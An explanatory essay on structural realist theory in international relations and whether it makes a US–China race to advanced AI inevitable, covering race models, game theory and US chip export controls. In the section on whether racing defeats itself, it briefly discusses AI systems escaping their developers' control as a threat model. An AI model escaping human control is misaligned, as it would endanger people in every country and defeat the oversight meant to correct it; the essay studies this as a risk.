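# Structural realism in international relations and the logic of AI races

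## What does structural realism say about competition between states?

Structural realism, also called neorealism, is a theory of international relations. According to the theory, states compete for security because no authority stands above them, and this condition and the distribution of power shape their conduct more than their leaders or regimes do. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the theory its standard form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Earlier realists such as Hans Morgenthau had traced the struggle for power to human nature, whereas Waltz traced it to the situation states face.

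Many people who argue that the United States and China must race to advanced AI rely on structural realist reasoning, often without naming it. Realists themselves disagree about how much states must compete when there is no world government, and about what other conditions that competition depends on.

### Waltz and the balance of power

Waltz wanted to explain why states as different at home as monarchies, republics and communist dictatorships have armed, allied and fought in much the same ways over the centuries. Explaining this by each state's internal politics would require a different cause each time for nearly the same result. Waltz looked instead for something that all of them share, which he called the structure of the system and defined by three elements.

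Structural realism starts with the ordering principle of the international system, which is anarchy. Anarchy here means that no authority above states can enforce their agreements or protect them, whereas a government can make its citizens keep their contracts. The term does not mean disorder, and it applies in peacetime as well as in war.

The second element is the functions of the units. In a hierarchy the parts specialise, as courts and armies do. Under anarchy every state has to tax, police and defend itself, so states perform much the same tasks even though their capabilities differ greatly. Since this element stays constant as long as anarchy lasts, Waltz could set it aside. The remaining element, the distribution of capabilities, does vary, and its most important feature is the number of great powers.

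Anarchy leads to self-help, meaning that each state must provide for its own security. Waltz assumed only that states want at least to survive, and from that he derived balancing, in which states act against a stronger or rising power by building up their own strength (internal balancing) or by forming alliances (external balancing). He contrasted this with how a party chooses its candidate. Once one contender looks likely to win, the others support that contender, because losing does them little harm and the winner has jobs to hand out. In a contest between states, the winner may be a danger to weaker states, so they have reason to join the other side.

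Competition also makes rivals alike. A state that falls behind in weapons or organisation puts itself at risk, so states copy what has worked for the most successful among them, as European armies copied the Prussian staff system after Prussia's victories of 1866 and 1870–71. Waltz thought competition made states' diplomatic manners alike too. The Bolsheviks came to power scorning diplomacy, but by the Genoa conference of 1922 their delegates were taking care to behave like everyone else's. This process doesn't require clever leaders. Waltz borrowed the logic from market economics, where firms that ignore competition fail whatever their owners think.

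Waltz considered a world of two great powers the most stable. When there are several, each depends on allies and has to guess what they will do. In 1914 Germany needed Austria-Hungary to survive, and the weaker ally helped pull the stronger into war. In the 1930s Hitler's opponents each hoped that another would stop him. Two powers each know that the other is the main threat, and they meet it mainly from their own resources. They tend to overreact, which Waltz thought a lesser evil than miscalculation. After the Soviet collapse, Waltz (2000) still held that competition among many powers is more complicated because they are less certain of one another's capabilities. However, the evidence that a world of two powers is more stable is thin, because it comes mostly from the Cold War, and both sides had nuclear weapons for nearly all of it.

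### Mearsheimer and the search for dominance

Waltz's version is now known as defensive realism: states seek enough power to be secure, and a state that gathers too much provokes resistance. John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago drew a harsher conclusion in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the founding text of offensive realism. Mearsheimer starts from five assumptions:

1. The international system is anarchic.
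2. Great powers have some offensive military capability, so they can hurt one another.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions.
4. Survival is the primary goal of great powers.
5. Great powers are rational. They think strategically about how others will respond.

Under these assumptions, states compete even if none of them is aggressive, because a neighbour has the means to attack, a state cannot rule out that it will someday want to, and nobody will come to the rescue. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for John Mearsheimer*, Mearsheimer compares the lack of a rescuer to dialling the emergency number and finding nobody at the other end. A state that puts survival first cannot reliably judge how much power is enough, because a margin that is comfortable today may prove thin once a rival has grown or changed its government. The only really safe position is hegemony, or dominance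 over all other states. Oceans put global hegemony out of reach, so great powers try to dominate their own region and keep anyone else from dominating another. Mearsheimer regards the United States as the one modern state to have managed this, and says that China's leaders would be fools not to want the same in Asia.

Offensive realists expect states to attack selectively. In Mearsheimer's account, states watch for opportunities and act when success looks likely and the losses small. In 2012 the political scientist Jonathan Kirshner pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Being a hegemon may well be safe, but trying to become one is dangerous. Napoleonic France, Germany twice and imperial Japan all tried, and each attempt ended in catastrophe. The United States succeeded, but against exceptionally weak neighbours. A state that cared about survival above everything might look at that record and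 decline to try. Mearsheimer had already argued in his 2001 book that aggression succeeds often enough to tempt a rational state, citing one count of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980 in which the side that started the war won 39. But most of those wars were not bids for hegemony, so the figure answers only part of Kirshner's objection.

The latest full statement of the position is Mearsheimer's article *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), which covers 226 years of great-power competition and the fifty years to come. According to a summary in India's World with the same title, he divides the record into four periods. From 1800 to 1945 there were several great powers and nine great-power wars. From 1945 to 1991 there were two great powers, which never fought each other directly. The United States was then the only great power until about 2017, by which time China's growing wealth had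 made it a great power and Russia had recovered. In the current period, he ranks the United States first, China a close second and Russia third.

Mearsheimer does not expect China to overtake the United States by 2076. He sees population and wealth as the foundations of power, and China's population is shrinking and ageing, whereas the United States can add people through immigration. India's World reports that he still thinks at least one major crisis between the two over the next half-century is "likely, maybe even highly likely", with Taiwan and the South and East China Seas the probable places. He also concedes that Russia's alignment with China is an anomaly, because Russia and the United States ought to be balancing together against China. He attributes this largely to the expansion of NATO.

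### The security dilemma

Both versions leave open what determines how hard states compete. Anarchy alone cannot explain it, because anarchy has been constant throughout modern history while arms races and wars have come and gone. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the most influential answer.

A security dilemma arises when the measures one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, leading them to respond in kind. Robert Jervis's example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet big enough for that could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever the British intended. States rarely have a way to protect themselves that threatens no one else, like a householder's window bars.

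Jervis used two simple games to show the consequences. In the Stag Hunt, every player likes joint cooperation best, but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing, so doubt about the others can prevent cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would rather exploit a cooperative partner than cooperate with it, and if the game is played only once, the rational move is to defect. How leaders rank the outcomes is therefore very important, and they can get the ranking wrong by leaving one out. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built, it would gain; if both Britain and Russia built, they would spend money and be no better off; if Russia alone built, Britain would be much worse off. The author recommended building, but never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

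Two variables decide how severe the dilemma is. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage, that is, whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory or to protect one's own. This depends partly on cost. Suppose each side can offset a dollar of the other's new forces by spending half a dollar. If the rival spends 100 dollars more, the state responds with 50, the rival with 25, and the exchange dies out before the total reaches 200. If offsetting a dollar takes two dollars, the increases are 100, 200, 400 and keep growing. The advantage also depends on timing. Where striking first brings a large benefit, a crisis can turn into a war that neither government wanted.

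The second variable is whether others can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Fortifications cannot occupy a neighbour's land, and mobile heavy guns are mainly of use to someone who plans to break through fortifications. Where the difference is visible, a peaceful state can arm itself without frightening anyone, and an aggressor gives itself away by what it buys. Jervis accepted that many weapons serve both purposes, and that interwar disarmament conferences spent much of their time arguing about the line. Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds:

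| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states behave like aggressors, and crises reward the first to strike. | The dilemma remains, but states can often find compatible levels of arms. Most periods of history come closest to this. |
| Offensive and defensive forces look different | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Its preparation gives warning. | Doubly stable. States can protect themselves without threatening others. |

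What leaders believe can matter more than the facts. Europe before 1914 resembled the doubly dangerous world because its generals thought that attack had the advantage. Machine guns and trenches in fact heavily favoured the defender, and Jervis judges that the doubly stable world was possible at the time, if anyone had understood the technology. Nuclear weapons have an effect similar to defence dominance, even though no one can defend a city against them, because a state that can retaliate after any attack has no need to strike first or to match every increase on the other side. Defences for cities then become the threatening weapon, since they would let their owner attack without fear of retaliation.

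Jervis also gives a case in which rivals deliberately made each other safer. Under the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands. Each could then defend its home waters, but neither could easily attack across the ocean. The arrangement worked for a time but broke down in the 1930s.

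Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, casts doubt on the idea that every small shift towards defence makes states better off. The paper models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage. When offence has an overwhelming advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. The worst case lies between these extremes, where states arm heavily to deter attack and the wars that do occur are long and destructive.

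In "Realists as Optimists" (1994/95), Charles Glaser used Jervis's variables to argue that the usual realist premises of anarchy, self-help and uncertainty about motives often favour cooperation. Realists emphasise the risk that a partner will cheat on an arms agreement, but an arms race is also risky, since a state may lose it or convince a merely frightened rival that it faces an aggressor. A state that cares only about its own security has to compare these risks, and restraint is sometimes safer. Restraint can also signal that a state isn't greedy, because a greedy state would be more reluctant to give up offensive weapons. Glaser concluded that self-help doesn't always mean racing. By the same reasoning, though, states should compete where offence dominates or where a show of restraint would leave them badly exposed.

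### Relative gains

Even a deal that nobody breaks may leave one partner ahead. Joseph Grieco made this the centre of his argument against liberal institutionalists such as Robert Keohane, who held that institutions can help self-interested states to cooperate under anarchy. As Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, saw it, they had misread the realist account of why anarchy inhibits cooperation. They concentrated on cheating and on absolute gains, what a state gets from a deal. Realists also worry about relative gains, what it gets compared with its partner, because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. Grieco wrote a state's utility as

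U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W the partner's gain, and k the state's concern about gaps. Take a deal that brings the state 3 and its partner 5, and let no deal be worth 0. At k = 1 the utility is 3 − 1 × 2 = 1, and the state accepts. At k = 2 it is 3 − 2 × 2 = −1, and the state turns down a gain of 3 because the other side would get 5. The turning point is k = 1.5. A modest side payment could rescue the deal: at k = 2, any transfer of more than 0.2 from the partner brings the state's utility above zero.

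The result depends on k, but the formula does not explain where k comes from. Robert Powell proposed an answer in 1991. In his model, states care only about their own gains, but a gap in gains matters when the state that is ahead can use its lead to attack the other. Where war would do little enough harm to the attacker to be a real option, a state has to refuse deals that favour its partner too much. If war would be ruinous for both, the gap is much less dangerous and cooperation becomes possible again. On this view, k depends on military technology and circumstance, and it can differ from one deal to the next between the same two states.

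In reply, Duncan Snidal (1991) found in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. A simple extension of Grieco's formula shows why. If a third state stays outside the deal and gains nothing, the average gain of the other two states is 2.5, below the first state's 3. If the first state compares itself with that average, the deal improves its relative position and it should accept at any value of k.

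The example works because the state weighs both of the others equally. If it fears only its partner, the third state no longer matters and the original calculation applies again. This affects Mearsheimer's count of three great powers, because if the United States and China watch each other far more closely than either watches Russia, their dealings may still resemble the two-state case, where Snidal agrees that concern about relative gains is strongest. In a later exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of answering it. He considered Powell constructive but said he had overlooked other reasons a state might care about a gap in gains.

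### What the theory does not claim

Waltz claimed to offer a theory of international politics, not a theory of foreign policy. His theory explains recurring patterns, such as the formation of balances against a dominant power and the spread of successful military methods. It does not predict which policy a government will adopt in a given year, or even that a balance will last once formed. States can ignore the pressures on them, but Waltz expected that those that did would tend to suffer for it. Alexander Wendt, the leading constructivist, raised an objection more basic than any about prediction, arguing that anarchy does not by itself make states enemies.

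Waltz did not always stay within his own limits. In 1993 he suggested that Germany and Japan would find it hard to keep living among nuclear powers without nuclear weapons of their own. More than thirty years later, neither has built one. A defender can answer that the pressure exists but American protection has so far offset it. That may be right, but one could give the same kind of answer for almost any policy a state chose.

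## Does the absence of a world government make an AI race inevitable?

In the late 2010s, analysts usually divided the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. In the Lawfare article *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that these categories cover only the last link in a chain of causes. They asked what had made the harmful choice attractive and traced causes in both directions.

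AI can change the incentives people face. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to the railways of 1914. According to one well-known account of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians dispute this account, but if it is right, the railways contributed to the war while working as designed. AI might similarly undermine nuclear deterrence. Better data analysis could reveal the submarines and missiles that a state relies on for retaliation, and a government that feared losing them would be under pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself.

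Incentives also change how people build AI. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian after engineers had switched off its emergency brake. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for the brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

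Within a country, legislatures and courts can ease such pressures by changing the rules for everyone at once, but there is no authority above states that could do this for them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed.

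### How much the argument owes to realism

Waltz called this missing authority anarchy, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe never mention him. They use "structure" in the general social-science sense, as the opposite of "agency", so the term covers the engineers at Uber as well as the great powers. Their article ends by calling for norms and institutions, and cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as evidence that rivals can build them. This position is closer to liberal institutionalism than to Waltz. Jess Whittlestone and a co-author add in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that structure is a way of looking at any risk, not a separate class of risks. The Uber crash was partly an accident and partly the product of bad incentives, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is "structural".

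Dafoe's work on the history of technology has a closer link to realism. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), he argued that economic and military competition limits which technologies societies can refuse. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that technology merely opens the door, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". A group that adopts a useful technology gains an advantage, and the others must copy it or lose resources to it. Waltz explained the spread of the Prussian staff system in much the same way. In his 2022 handbook chapter *AI Governance*, Dafoe uses realist vocabulary outright. He describes great powers as living under anarchy, with force as everyone's last resort, and derives the security dilemma from that.

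But the pressure to adopt technology varies. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad found that over about two centuries, states adopted new technologies faster when power was spread more widely among them. As with arms races, anarchy alone cannot explain the difference.

### The inevitability argument

The claim that states must race to advanced AI goes well beyond anything in Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Its advocates seldom set it out in full, but it needs at least four premises:

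1. No authority above states can enforce an agreement to hold AI back.
2. No state can be sure what a rival would do with a lead.
3. The state that builds sufficiently advanced AI first will gain a very large advantage, perhaps a decisive one, meaning a lead big enough to impose its will on all rivals.
4. No state can verify that a rival is holding back.

If all four are true, a state that restrains itself is trusting its survival to a rival whose intentions it can't know and whose behavior it can't check. So each state races, even if it would prefer that none did.

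Maurizio Tinnirello made the argument in openly realist terms in a 2019 book chapter on offensive realism and AI. In Mearsheimer's theory, oceans prevent any state from dominating the whole world. Superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might remove that limit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites Tinnirello for the possibility that a state with such a system could turn anarchy into hierarchy. An offensive realist would expect great powers to want that dominance badly, and to fear even more that another state might gain it.

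In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the version of the argument for racing that had the most influence in Washington and Silicon Valley. In *Situational Awareness* he urged the United States to compete fiercely with China, partly because, he argued, a country with a healthy lead could use some of that time to make its systems safe, whereas a country in a close race could not. Later that year a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans.

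Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, accepted part of this reasoning in 2024, when he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a lead and then bargain from strength. But his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, departs from the view that anarchy leaves no choice, because calling for the frontier to be paced makes sense only if someone can set the pace.

Realism supplies only half of the argument. The lack of an enforcer and the uncertainty about intentions come from Mearsheimer's assumptions, but how much a state gains by winning and how hard it is to verify an agreement are facts, or guesses, about a particular technology, and may differ between AI and tanks. Dafoe gives a reason to think the pressure to race is stronger with AI than with nuclear weapons. Once a state could retaliate after any attack, extra warheads added little, which is why China kept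 fewer than 300 for nearly six decades. AI may not reach such a point, and each further improvement might be worth as much as the last.

The argument also depends on the assumption, which its advocates rarely spell out, that racing is less dangerous to a state than falling behind. Most of the serious objections challenge this assumption.

### Rising powers and the Thucydides Trap

Some writing that treats a US–China race as inevitable relies on a different theory, power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski set out in *World Politics* (1958). Organski saw the international system as a hierarchy headed by a dominant state that had shaped the rules to suit itself. He argued that war is most likely when a challenger that dislikes those rules becomes about as strong as the dominant state.

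Organski thought overwhelming power kept the peace. Waltz, who started from anarchy, instead expected stability between two equal great powers and resistance to a dominant one. A large American lead in AI should therefore discourage a challenge on Organski's view, but drive other states to balance against it on Waltz's.

Graham Allison of Harvard popularised a related idea as the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian's remark that the growth of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta made war inevitable. In *Destined for War* (2017), Allison counted 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war.

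Critics have objected to how Allison chose and described the cases. Japan in 1941 was not about to displace the United States, whose economy was several times larger. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russia at least as much as Britain feared the growth of Germany, so it is hard to say who was the rising power. The only two cases that Allison dates after 1945, the Cold War and the rise of reunified Germany within Europe, ended without war. Two cases are weak evidence, particularly as nobody expected Britain or France to fight Germany in the 1990s. But the earlier cases come from a world without nuclear weapons, so a rate of 12 wars in 16 cases is a poor guide to what nuclear powers will do.

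Allison has since applied the idea to AI, which he places at the forefront of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen". AI fits the theory in one respect, because it might shift power in months instead of decades. Many researchers think that AI systems able to do AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which each generation quickly builds a better one. A state that expected to be helpless in two years would have little reason to rely on a rival's promises, since under anarchy nobody could enforce them later. But the danger comes from the speed of the shift, and the theory does not imply that the threatened state will respond by racing. It might instead bargain while it still has leverage, or attack.

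### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

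A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, but considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the follower can expect s(1 − e). To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ. It prefers to stay behind as long as

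s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e).

With a lead of Δ = 0.2, enmity makes an enormous difference:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Risk of disaster (1 − s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

Armstrong and colleagues' model includes much of the realist picture. No one can enforce a safety standard, the teams cannot make binding promises, and the winner takes everything. Enmity works much like Grieco's concern about relative gains. All of this holds in every row of the table, but the risk ranges from 80% to zero. In this model, the absence of an enforcer allows a reckless race, but whether one happens depends on how much the rivals fear each other's success and how close they are in the race.

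The model gives some support to Aschenbrenner, because a larger lead increases safety. But it fixes the lead before the game begins, so it leaves out how a rival might react if it saw the leader trying to pull further ahead, which is the central worry in the security dilemma.

Armstrong and colleagues were also surprised to find that information can increase the risk. In one example, two teams have total enmity, and their capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is one half. If both capabilities are public, the leader knows exactly how much safety it has to give up to stay ahead, so its safety level equals the gap between them. That gap averages one third, so the average risk rises to two thirds. More competitors can also raise the risk, because the two best teams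 are then likely to be closer in capability. With five teams and public capabilities, the average risk in this example is five sixths.

This result challenges the hope that openness will calm a race, but it concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities, not of their precautions. Dafoe argues that restraint becomes harder when states can't see each other's risky behaviour. Each may then come to think it is more careful than its rivals, and take more risk in response to recklessness it only imagines.

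Dafoe uses another simple model, the war of attrition, in which two players bid up the level of risk until one gives way. Under standard assumptions, each is willing to bid about a third of the value of the prize. If leaders thought that winning would improve on today's world by as much as a nuclear war would worsen it, they would accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. Rational players in this game stop well short of certain disaster. Dafoe expects real leaders to take greater risks, since they will be playing for the first time and may care about honour or overrate their chances. People can overbid in a similar way in auctions where every bidder has to pay, so that the bids add up to more than the prize is worth.

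In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the research organisation RAND use the more familiar Prisoner's Dilemma to model the race. If states play it only once, mutual racing is the only rational outcome. The argument that a race is inevitable depends on a game like this. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, the leader may choose complete safety if enmity is low or its lead is large. Which game fits AI depends on whether states prefer winning a race to having no race at all.

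### Does racing defeat itself?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that people who model an AI race as a Prisoner's Dilemma rank the outcomes incorrectly. Katzke and Futerman accept the main assumptions behind racing: superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and understand this. But a technology that powerful would also be extremely dangerous to pursue. A rival that expected defeat would have reason to strike first, the developer might lose control of the system, and a government that kept control could use it against its own citizens.

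If these dangers are large enough, the game becomes what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, the Stag Hunt that Jervis described. Suppose winning safely is worth 1, mutual restraint 0.7 and catastrophe 0. A state that could race unopposed with a 10% risk of catastrophe would expect a payoff of 0.9, and would be tempted to break any agreement. At a 40% risk it would expect only 0.6, and would rather hold back as long as its rival did too. It might still race if it expected the rival to race. But mutual restraint would also be a stable outcome, and a better one, so the state would have no incentive to cheat on it. This argument accepts anarchy, self-help and the priority of survival, and resembles Kirshner's objection to Mearsheimer about bids for hegemony.

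Rendall and colleagues warn that a state that starts a race may lose it or provoke a war, for instance over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. They doubt that a state would wage preventive war, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. However, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

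Unlike earlier arms races, an AI race carries the risk of losing control over the AI itself. A superintelligence that escaped either American or Chinese control would threaten both countries. Rendall and colleagues conclude that no state has an interest in its rival failing at safety. Even a purely selfish government therefore has reason to share what it learns about safety, as the United States did in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

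They also question Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and make the world safe afterwards. The plan would work only if China let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either submitted to American terms or was overthrown with acceptable losses. The United States would also have to use its lead to work on safety. Nothing in realism suggests that it would, since a state that fears its rivals will usually use an advantage for something else.

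The usual answer is that losing to a dictatorship would be so terrible that even a large risk is worth taking. A state could hold this view consistently, and in the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, it would be setting enmity close to 1. But the view depends on a judgement about the rival, which doesn't follow from anarchy alone.

The Stanford political scientist James Fearon doubts that winning an AI race would bring as large an advantage as the argument assumes. In a chapter of the RAND volume *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he says he thinks AGI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A disarming first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at nearly the same moment, through thousands of steps that no one can rehearse together.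 If there were a thousand independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, all of them would succeed only 37% of the time. The defender can make such a strike harder by adding decoys.

Perfect missile defence faces similar problems. Weapons can change course in flight, and a state that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle bombs into the enemy's country or release them from underwater drones. Fearon uses North Korea to show what deterrence can do. The country has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. He compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting risk and the side that cares more may win. Faster economic growth from AI would not change how such crises work.

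If Fearon is right, the leader in AI gains wealth and better conventional forces but still cannot safely conquer or dictate to a nuclear rival, so the case for taking extreme risks to be first is weak. If he is wrong, and AI could make nuclear deterrence ineffective, the rival has a very strong reason to strike before that happens. Either case weakens the argument that a race is inevitable, because the more a state could gain by winning, the more dangerous the race becomes.

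Fearon concedes that a state able to protect its own networks while disabling an enemy's could gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least for a time. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that act as independent threats, and he doubts the value of trying to define a superintelligence that no one can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable.

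States can also race for an advantage that AI cannot actually give them. In the same volume, Karl Mueller of RAND stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, and that fear of a disarming strike could lead to war even if no such strike were possible. The contributors disagree about how to deal with this. Sarah Kreps sees the greatest danger in a long period when nobody knows what the other side has, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage expects speed to make developers cut corners. Kreps and colleagues do not resolve the disagreement.

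## Do the United States and China behave as the theory predicts?

American controls on chip sales to China are realists' best evidence. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies. He now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce advanced chips.

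The United States and China had both profited from the chip trade, and American export controls cost American firms billions of dollars. Concern about relative gains explains that sacrifice more easily than concern about absolute gains does. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the world's chipmaking machinery, added their own restrictions under American pressure. China spent heavily on its chip industry and limited exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. These actions fit the realist idea of balancing, which includes holding a rising rival back.

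### Tightening and loosening

American policy since 2025 is harder to reconcile with the theory. In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, though it did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In April 2025 the administration halted sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. It reversed that decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 President Trump cleared the much more powerful H200 for sale to China, asking for 25% of the revenue.

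By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The figures come from a congressional report described in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, all of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military.

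Few of these chips arrived. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, called the shipments "trivial", as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. This was partly because Beijing was reluctant to allow purchases. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) attributes that reluctance to fears that American chips would hold back China's own chip industry and make its networks less secure. Demand for computing power eventually led Chinese officials to plan to allow limited purchases, possibly fewer than 200,000 chips in total. By comparison, one large data centre can use more than 400,000 chips of the newer Blackwell generation.

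Washington tightened its export controls again in November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide Chinese-owned companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster adds that exporters now need licences for five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China despite having approvals.

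Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that no further curbs were needed, but Congress was preparing some anyway. In early December lawmakers were attaching three bills to the annual defence bill, one of which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The scandal helped this measure along, but Senator Jim Banks had already got it into the Senate's version of the defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026).

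### Can realism explain both?

A realist can defend the sales. Huang argued that they kept Chinese developers dependent on American technology and denied customers to Nvidia's Chinese competitor Huawei. China could also retaliate against export controls, and realists expect states to bargain when each can hurt the other. China dominates the supply of rare-earth magnets, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that the resumption of H20 sales was part of a deal over them.

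But if the theory fits a ban in April and a sale in July equally well, it doesn't explain either decision. The balance of power between the two countries barely changed in those three months, and domestic interests explain the timing much better. Nvidia lobbied hard to keep its Chinese market, and the government wanted a share of the revenue. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster. By November 2026 Bessent was publicly accusing Lutnick of failing to keep Nvidia chips out of China. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), announced the new rule and, unusually, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

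Supporters of tough controls complain about the same inconsistency. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) argues that Washington can't claim to want to win the race while protecting loopholes for China.

The companies also matter far more than a state-centred theory would suggest. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, and private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024.

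Neoclassical realists, whose school Gideon Rose named in 1998, argue that the international system puts pressure on states but domestic politics determines how and when a government responds. The controls fit this description. Since October 2022 Washington has expanded them "in fits and starts", as Morrison Foerster puts it, and even when it approved the H200 it did not allow direct sales of the Blackwell line. International pressure may explain why the controls have expanded overall over four years, while lobbying, trade talks and scandal may explain the reversals.

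Waltz claimed only to explain patterns, so he could accept that division of labour. People who argue that an AI race is inevitable need the theory to do more than explain patterns. If they expect the race to be decided within two or three years, a reversal that lasts six months matters a great deal, and the theory can't predict it.

### How far behind is China?

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release many of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best American models are mostly closed, so people can use them only through a service the developer controls. Analysts therefore often use the gap between open and closed models as a rough measure of the gap between the two countries.

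The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tailor their training to public tests, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

The measure is rough because some Chinese models are closed and some open ones are American. It also leaves out anything laboratories have built but not released. Still, the gap is small compared with the difference in hardware. According to Segal, in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China had about 15%.

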